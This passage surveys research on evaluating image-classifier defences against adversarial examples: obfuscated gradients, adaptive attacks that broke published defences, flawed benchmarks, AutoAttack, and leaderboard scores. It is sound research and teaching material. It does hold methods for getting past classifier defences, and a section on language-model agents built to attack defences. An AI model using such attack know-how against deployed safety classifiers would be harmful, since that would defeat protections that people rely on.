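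Obfuscated gradients are a special case of gradient masking in which the designer, sometimes unintentionally, builds the defence in a way that denies attackers useful gradients. Masking can also arise during training, as when single-step adversarial training distorts the network's loss surface so that its gradients mislead an attacker.

Athalye and colleagues found three types of obfuscated gradients. Gradients are "shattered" when the defence includes an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding, or when its arithmetic is numerically unstable. They are "stochastic" when the defence randomises its computation each time it classifies an image, so a gradient computed for one run may be wrong for the next. They "vanish" or "explode" when the image passes through a very long chain of computations. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains.

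A shattered gradient may add little robustness, as the two-pixel classifier shows. Suppose the classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the logits. Tiny changes to the image at (0.5, 0.5) then don't change the logits, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't move the image. An evaluator who used FGSM would therefore record perfect robustness at every budget. But the image at (0.44, 0.34) rounds to (0.4, 0.3), where the difference between the logits is 1.2 + 1.2 − 2.5 = −0.1, so the classifier labels it "dark". Rounding has raised the smallest successful L-infinity change only from about 0.143 to just over 0.15.

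These are the accuracies that remained after the new attacks, for each defence on its own. An L-infinity budget of 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defence | What it does | Data and measure | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | compresses the image or rebuilds parts of it | ImageNet, L2 | 0% |
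| Activation pruning | switches off units at random | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing | rescales and pads the image at random | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Local dimensionality | detects adversarial examples by their distance from their neighbours | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 9% |
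| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST, L2 | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains partly on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 47% |

Some of the original papers contained signs that the attacks used to test their defences were too weak. The thermometer encoding paper combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. It also reported only 67% accuracy on examples transferred from another network, which shouldn't happen if the white-box attack works well. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. The random resizing paper dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". When Athalye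 and colleagues ran one, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims Mądry and colleagues had made for PGD training, and they noted that the original evaluation had included all the checks for obfuscated gradients that they recommend. Athalye's two co-authors had invented the CW attack, and the team used it for L2 changes and PGD for L-infinity changes. If CW fully broke PGD training, they were well placed to show it. They warned, however, that PGD training was difficult to apply to ImageNet and gave only limited protection when the size of changes was measured in other ways.

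Cascade training holds up less well. It saves time by training the final network on single-step examples, along with stored examples from an earlier network. Its developers tested it with the CW attack and reported an accuracy of about 16%, so they did not overstate its robustness. PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same small perturbation budget. CW therefore nearly broke one variant of adversarial training, but that variant relies mainly on single-step examples, which were already known to be weak.

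### Adaptive attacks that were not strong enough

Athalye and colleagues recommended that designers test their defences with adaptive attacks. An evaluator designs such an attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the evaluator has to design a new attack. This is similar to keeping a test set aside until a model is finished.

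Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended network. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack.

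The designers' adaptive attacks were weak. Some designers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others chose a loss function that was hard to optimise, or one whose maximum might not be an adversarial example, so even a perfect search could fail. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. Carlini was most worried that many of the papers argued at length that their results did not come from disrupting the attacker's optimisation, when they did.

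Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they selected. They picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. But they made their selection in advance and reported every case, and the designers of all but one defence replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

None of the thirteen defences was ordinary PGD training, although one was called "asymmetrical adversarial training". Several designers had combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added component weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned from good adversarial examples.

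Carlini says the problem persists because good evaluations are difficult, there are too few qualified reviewers for the fifty to a hundred defences submitted to each big conference, and designers gain nothing by breaking their own work, since a broken defence is hard to publish. He adds that reviewers tend to reject modest claims about narrow threat models, which encourages designers to overclaim. This is one experienced attacker's opinion, but it is consistent with the pattern of overstated robustness.

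Reviewers were still missing this error in 2024. Sabre, a defence accepted at a major security conference, reportedly cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces the result to a bug in the evaluation code that masked the gradients. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described, which also had a bug. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) points out that the figures in the Sabre paper contained all the evidence that something was wrong.

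### Automating the re-evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a benchmark that tests this by having language-model agents attack 75 implementations of defences. Of these, 51 are researchers' own code or independent versions of it, and the other 24 are known defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. An agent gets the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy.

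Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report in the conference version of their paper that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. In the earlier preprint, the best single agent on the real defences obtained usable gradients for 22 of the 51 and a working multi-step attack for 11. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, so that following them did not lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right correction. Old code was also part of the difficulty, since no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library.

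These agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. At the time, an agent's failure to break a defence was very weak evidence that the defence worked. The criterion for success is also somewhat arbitrary. Mądry's original CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD. It would count as unbroken because 45.8% is about two points above the threshold of half its clean accuracy (43.65%).

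### A large comparison that misled: DEEPSEC

*DEEPSEC* (2019), by Xiang Ling and colleagues, is a large comparison that readers might consult instead of individual papers to learn which defences work. The platform includes 16 attacks and 13 defences, according to the project's web page, DeepSec's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. The paper appeared at a top security conference, and in the abstract Ling and colleagues recommend the platform as a benchmark for future research.

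Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, argues that Ling and colleagues' DEEPSEC results don't support their claims. The most serious problem is that they generated adversarial examples on undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. They call this a white-box evaluation, but it measures only how well attacks transfer. Carlini says that most of the defences they describe as "more or less" effective have no robustness at all to the best attacks known at the time.

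The comparison also averages over attacks when it should take the worst case, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. A reported robustness of 60% can mean that attacks fail 60% of the time if the attacker picks a distance measure at random (L-infinity 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%) and then picks at random from the available attacks.

Some attack success rates can't be compared with each other because they are percentages of different numbers of images. Ling and colleagues report that a single-step attack fooled a PGD-trained network 39% of the time and its iterated version 16.3%. The first figure covers only the 134 images on which the attack had fooled the undefended network, while the second covers 1,000. The attacks therefore fooled the PGD-trained network on about 52 and 163 images respectively, so the iterated version was about three times as effective.

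There were also errors in the code or its settings. On MNIST, at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, FGSM had a success rate of 30.4% in *DEEPSEC* but 66% when Carlini ran his own version on the same network. When he ran the original code 16 times, its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. *DEEPSEC* does not report this variation. In another result, attacks did worse at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2, which is impossible if they are run properly, because every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.

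PGD training did particularly badly in Ling and colleagues' comparison. They mixed clean images into the training, used a small network, and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. Perhaps as a result, they concluded that a weak form of adversarial training worked better than PGD training, which contradicts earlier measurements. So the comparison made most defences look too strong but probably made PGD training look too weak, which could give readers a poor opinion of adversarial training.

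Carlini checked four of the attacks and one of the defences, and found a significant flaw in each. It is unknown how many of the others have flaws, but the replayed attacks and the averaging affect the whole comparison.

### A test procedure

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide to evaluation and the two re-examinations suggest the following procedure. Evaluators have to adapt the steps to each defence, so they need to understand the reasons as well as the steps.

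1. **State the perturbation set and what the attacker knows.** Otherwise, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or refuted by any large enough change. The budget should be small enough that the true label can't change.
2. **Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** An attack with no limit on size should always succeed, so one that still fails is not working. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows. On MNIST, the typical L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no claim of robustness much beyond that can be right.
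3. **Check that stronger attackers do better.** Extra steps and fuller access should only help an attacker. If the weaker attacker wins, or if random changes succeed where gradients fail, the gradients are probably misleading.
4. **Vary the loss, the starting points and the number of steps.** An attack can stall for reasons peculiar to one setting. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starts, and doubling the number of steps to check that success doesn't increase. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but in one published case even a million were necessary.
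5. **Design an attack for this particular defence.** The earlier checks catch familiar failures, and a new defence may fail in a new way. The evaluator should ask why existing attacks might fail and then change them accordingly.
6. **Report accuracy against budget, image by image.** An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools the first 50 of 100 images and another fools the other 50. Each leaves 50% accuracy, and so does their average, but robust accuracy is zero.

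Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences, including PGD training, don't meet every item. They also regret that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against an attacker unaware of the defence without making clear that this test was only a minimum. Other researchers had cited that work to justify not testing against stronger attackers.

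The procedure also needs a problem with clear limits. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacks has moved to language models, where problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attacker may enter any text, so there is no budget to vary. Another language model often judges whether the output is harmful, and it can be wrong. The original evaluations of some language-model defences have also overestimated robustness. Rando and colleagues concede that the field may have moved from a toy problem to the real one, but doubt it can solve the real one without first making progress on narrower problems.

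### Applying the procedure to the claim about CW

The claim that CW fully breaks adversarial training fails at the first step, because it gives no perturbation set. Supplying one makes it testable. These are the results of the checks on CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 unless the table gives another:

| Check | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Larger L2 budget, best of three attacks | 56.1% at 0.5; 24.4% at 1.0 |
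| One step or many | FGSM 56.1%; 20-step PGD 45.8% |
| Transferred or white-box, seven-step PGD | 64.2%; 50.0% |
| CW loss or usual loss | 46.8%; 45.8% |
| One start or ten, 20-step PGD | 47.04%; 45.21% |
| Attacks by outsiders | 47% (Athalye and colleagues); 44.71% (an August 2018 entry in the public challenge) |

As expected, larger budgets, more steps and more access all help the attacker. Neither the CW loss nor outside attackers pushed accuracy at 8/255 far below 45%. The rows cover more than one network, so small differences between them mean little.

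The fifth step, an attack designed for the defence, is easier here than for most defences. After training, an adversarially trained network works like any other. It doesn't round, randomise or clean its input, so an attacker has nothing obvious to get around. *AutoAdvExBench* includes only a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training because they differ in how they train but not in how to attack them. The variants can still differ in how accurate they remain under attack, and a network can still learn to mask its gradients, so the other checks remain necessary.

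The same checks identify bad claims about adversarial training. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets fail the fourth check, because multi-step attacks destroy the accuracy they keep under a one-step attack. The claim that Mądry's MNIST network resists L2 changes fails the third, because a weaker attacker does better than a stronger one. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy under PGD but only 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels.

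CW alone would probably not have exposed this error. Rony and colleagues found that an MNIST network from Mądry's group, possibly the same one, still had 73.0% accuracy under CW at that budget.

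## Current tests and scores of adversarially trained classifiers

Any single attack can miss adversarial examples that a different kind would find. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune for each new defence. It has become the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, the network that Mądry's group published in 2017 keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best network now keeps about 75%.

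### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs these attacks in order, and each one works only on the images that survived the attacks before it:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size, maximises the usual cross-entropy loss for 100 steps.
2. APGD then uses a loss derived from the CW loss. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
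3. FAB, a minimum-distance attack, treats the boundary between the correct class and each of the same nine classes as locally flat and looks for the nearest point across it. The result counts only if it is within the budget.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The original CW attack is not one of the four, but FAB is, and it also looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification.

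Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on that size. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set. In a 100-step run, it first checks progress after 22 steps, then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

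Croce and Hein compared APGD with six differently tuned versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the CW loss. Its average gain over the best single version of PGD was only about one percentage point, so its main benefit is removing the need to choose a step size. The choice of loss mattered more, since average accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the CW loss.

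### From the CW loss to the difference of logits ratio

Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish without changing any predicted label, as happens with defensive distillation. For one CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, this gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. The network's accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under the same attack with the second loss.

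The CW loss avoids this problem because it is a simple difference between logits, but it still grows with their scale. Moderate rescaling doesn't matter to an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. They therefore divided the CW loss by another difference between logits, to give the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

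DLR = (largest wrong logit − correct logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have logits of 3 and 1. The CW loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. If a designer multiplies all the logits by 100, the CW loss becomes −200 but the DLR loss is still −0.5.

The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. At these logits, the CW loss rises equally fast when the second logit rises or the correct one falls. The DLR loss rises twice as fast when the second logit rises as when either the correct or the third logit falls, so the attack concentrates on giving one wrong class the highest logit.

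The targeted version puts the target class's logit in the numerator and replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest. Without this replacement, the loss would be −1 whenever the correct class had the largest logit and the target class the third-largest, so its gradient would be zero.

Across the 43 networks, attacks using the CW loss left up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than those using the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points less. DLR is therefore the safer choice, though the two were usually close. Targeting particular classes also strengthened the attack. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left 46.03% accuracy even with five restarts, making it a weaker attack than APGD with cross-entropy, which left 44.75%. Trying nine target classes in turn reduced the DLR figure to 44.28%.

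### How much the first tests overstated robustness

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Its accuracy figure was lower than the published one for all but one network, where it was 0.03 points higher. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. These are the results for networks described earlier:

| Training | Data and budget | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
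|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| FGSM from a random start (Wong) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| "Free" training (Shafahi) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| PGD (Mądry) | MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| FGSM from a random start (Wong) | MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 88.77% | 82.93% |
| DDN examples (Rony) | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 67.6% | 66.44% |

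The first PGD test of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network therefore overstated its robustness by three points, mostly because it ran PGD from a single start.

Other defences' scores fell much further, one from a reported 66.9% to 26.93% and another from 31.4% to zero. Several defences that had been presented as the best available proved much less robust than Mądry's network.

### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

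*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to build the public ranking mentioned earlier. The ranking's perturbation limits are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet. The organisers run the test themselves. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, the ranking also shows the lower accuracy.

A standard test can't assess every kind of defence, so the ranking generally accepts only networks that have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation procedure on the image. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules mostly make attacks harder to run without adding much robustness. Ordinary adversarial training meets all three.

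AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets the rules. It therefore prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks, since such a drop may indicate gradient masking. The organisers then call for an adaptive attack. They based this rule on a network with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced accuracy to 7.40%.

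Croce and colleagues also found that most L-infinity-trained networks are underconfident, meaning they assign lower probabilities to their predictions than their accuracy justifies. This fits the earlier explanation of why the CW loss often does better than cross-entropy on such networks, but doesn't test that explanation directly.

### The best scores in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks that RobustBench listed in July 2026. The newest dated from 2024. The top network in every ranking used MeanSparse, an addition to an already trained network:

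| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Same network without MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.28% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.78% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 59.56% |

RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested one ImageNet network against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3. Its accuracy fell from 55.3% on clean images to 28.3% under attack.

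*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) measures the mean and spread of each internal channel of the network over the training images. When a value in a channel is close to that channel's mean, MeanSparse replaces it with the mean. This blocks many of the small internal changes that an attacker causes, but hardly affects clean accuracy.

MeanSparse also masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, because the output is flat wherever the replacement applies. They give some evidence that the gain is real. On a small network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. An adaptive attack that avoided the blocked changes reduced accuracy to 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the same network without MeanSparse. An undefended network still had near-zero accuracy at 8/255 with MeanSparse added, so the masking is too weak to stop APGD by itself.

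However, they ran the adaptive attack only on the small network. A more convincing test would attack the large networks with gradients computed as if MeanSparse were absent. Until someone does this, the scores in the last column are safer to quote, and the difference is only two or three points.

Several of the top networks in the ImageNet ranking are also closely related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) considered the 24 highest-ranked networks as of February 2025 for a comparison with human judgements, but excluded seven as too similar to networks already in the study. The seven were two networks, smaller versions of them, and networks built on them.

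### What raised the scores

The main steps on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255, were:

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD (Mądry) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Additional images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | PGD with early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Larger network and additional images | 91.10% | 65.88% |
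| 2023 | Images from better generative models | 93.26% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Still larger network and more generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, splits the training loss in two:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how much the network's probabilities change between the clean image x and an altered image x′ within the budget. This term doesn't use the correct label. A developer can raise β to give more weight to stable outputs and less to clean accuracy.

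TRADES gained nine points over Mądry's network, but its loss function may not account for the whole gain. PGD training with early stopping, which uses a version of the network saved before its robustness starts to decline, did equally well without TRADES. When Amini and colleagues trained the same small network both ways, PGD training gave 49.12% robust accuracy and TRADES gave 47.03%. But they set TRADES's β to only 0.6, and a higher value might have improved its result.

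More data made a larger difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers first added real images from elsewhere, then images from generative models. One 2021 network reached 64.64% with a million generated images and no additional real ones.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took this furthest. Their best network trained on about 300 million different generated images, with one real image for every seven generated ones. Another trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%. They used TRADES with β = 5 and a running average of the weights. These methods are all still adversarial training on multi-step examples.

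### Scaling and human performance

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on datasets of 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula to the loss:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but neither affects E. Better generated images reduce both B and E.

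The fits suggest that network size and data should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the record network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute, scored 71.59%, about one point higher.

The same formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation over almost nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and a better training method could change the curve. Still, given this result, larger versions of current methods are unlikely to solve the problem with a practical amount of computation.

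To save time, Bartoldson and colleagues measured robust accuracy for these fits with 40 steps of PGD on the CW loss instead of AutoAttack. They say this usually gives figures about one percentage point higher. PGD on the CW loss alone is therefore nearly as strong as AutoAttack on such networks, and the best of them keep around 75% accuracy against it.

To test whether people could read the altered images, three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. On average, they were right about 64% of the time. They did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions, so the attack had made many images harder for people too. If people got all the other test images right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

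The researchers used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

A budget of 8/255 therefore doesn't always preserve the true label, which a fair test requires, and 100% accuracy may be impossible. The exact ceiling is much less certain, because only three people were tested, all from the same team, and the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might have lowered human accuracy further.

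### What robustness still costs

Adversarially trained networks are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared each one with the best undefended network on the same data, and also with an undefended network of the same or a similar architecture:

| Data and measure | Average loss against a similar architecture | Top robust network's loss against the best undefended one |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 7.6 points | 5.9 points |
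| CIFAR-10, L2 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 17.5 points | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 8.5 points | 12.2 points |

The last column overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best undefended networks also have better architectures and often more training data. The middle column is a fairer comparison, but about half of its matches are only approximate. It may also understate the drop for networks that trained on millions of generated images, since the matching undefended networks usually trained without them.

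Adversarial training also still takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, before counting the larger networks and datasets. Amini and colleagues trained a small network to about 49% robust accuracy in six hours on one high-end GPU, so most of the extra compute goes into the last 25 points of robust accuracy. Single-step methods need even less. In Pan's comparison, the only method to beat his 50.45% on a small network was multi-step training with averaged weights, which took several times as much compute.

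Longer training can make a network less robust. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. The decline is gradual, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, and it also affects multi-step training. Some of the best networks still have a large gap between training and test accuracy under attack. Amini and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy on the 2023 record network and found 94.69% accuracy on training images but 73.45% on test images. On clean images, the figures were 99.37% and 93.26%.

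This gap shows that accuracy on the training images is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, though it doesn't show when the network's test robustness peaked. Developers usually save the network after every epoch and keep the most robust version. They should choose that version using separate validation images, because choosing it on the test images, as Amini and colleagues did for their small networks, makes the final score slightly too high. Generated images probably help too, because a network that rarely trains on the same image twice has less chance to memorise it.

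Robustness also falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that ten-step PGD training of a small CIFAR-10 network gave AutoAttack scores of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last score is close to the 10% a network could get by giving every image the same label.

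### Certified defences

All these scores come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. A certified defence also has a lower bound, because it comes with a method for proving that no change within the budget can alter a particular image's label.

Robustness is easier to prove when the designer builds the network for certification, for example by limiting how fast its logits can change. Croce and colleagues note that if a network wasn't trained for certification, its proven robustness is often far below its true robustness.

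On MNIST, the proven lower bound on robust accuracy can be close to the upper bound found by attacks. The most robust network that Croce and Hein tested at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 came from a certified defence. Its proven accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 points. Mądry's network kept 88.50% under AutoAttack.

Certified networks are much further behind on CIFAR-10. *LipShiFT* (2025) compares several of them at an L2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), less than a third of RobustBench's 0.5. One large network had 78.5% clean accuracy and 71.3% under AutoAttack. Its proven accuracy can't be higher than 71.3%, because an image can't be proven robust if an attack on it succeeds. The best adversarially trained network without MeanSparse keeps 84.97% accuracy at the larger budget, at least 13 points above the certified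 network's proven accuracy. Stronger certified networks exist, so the gap to the best of them is probably smaller.
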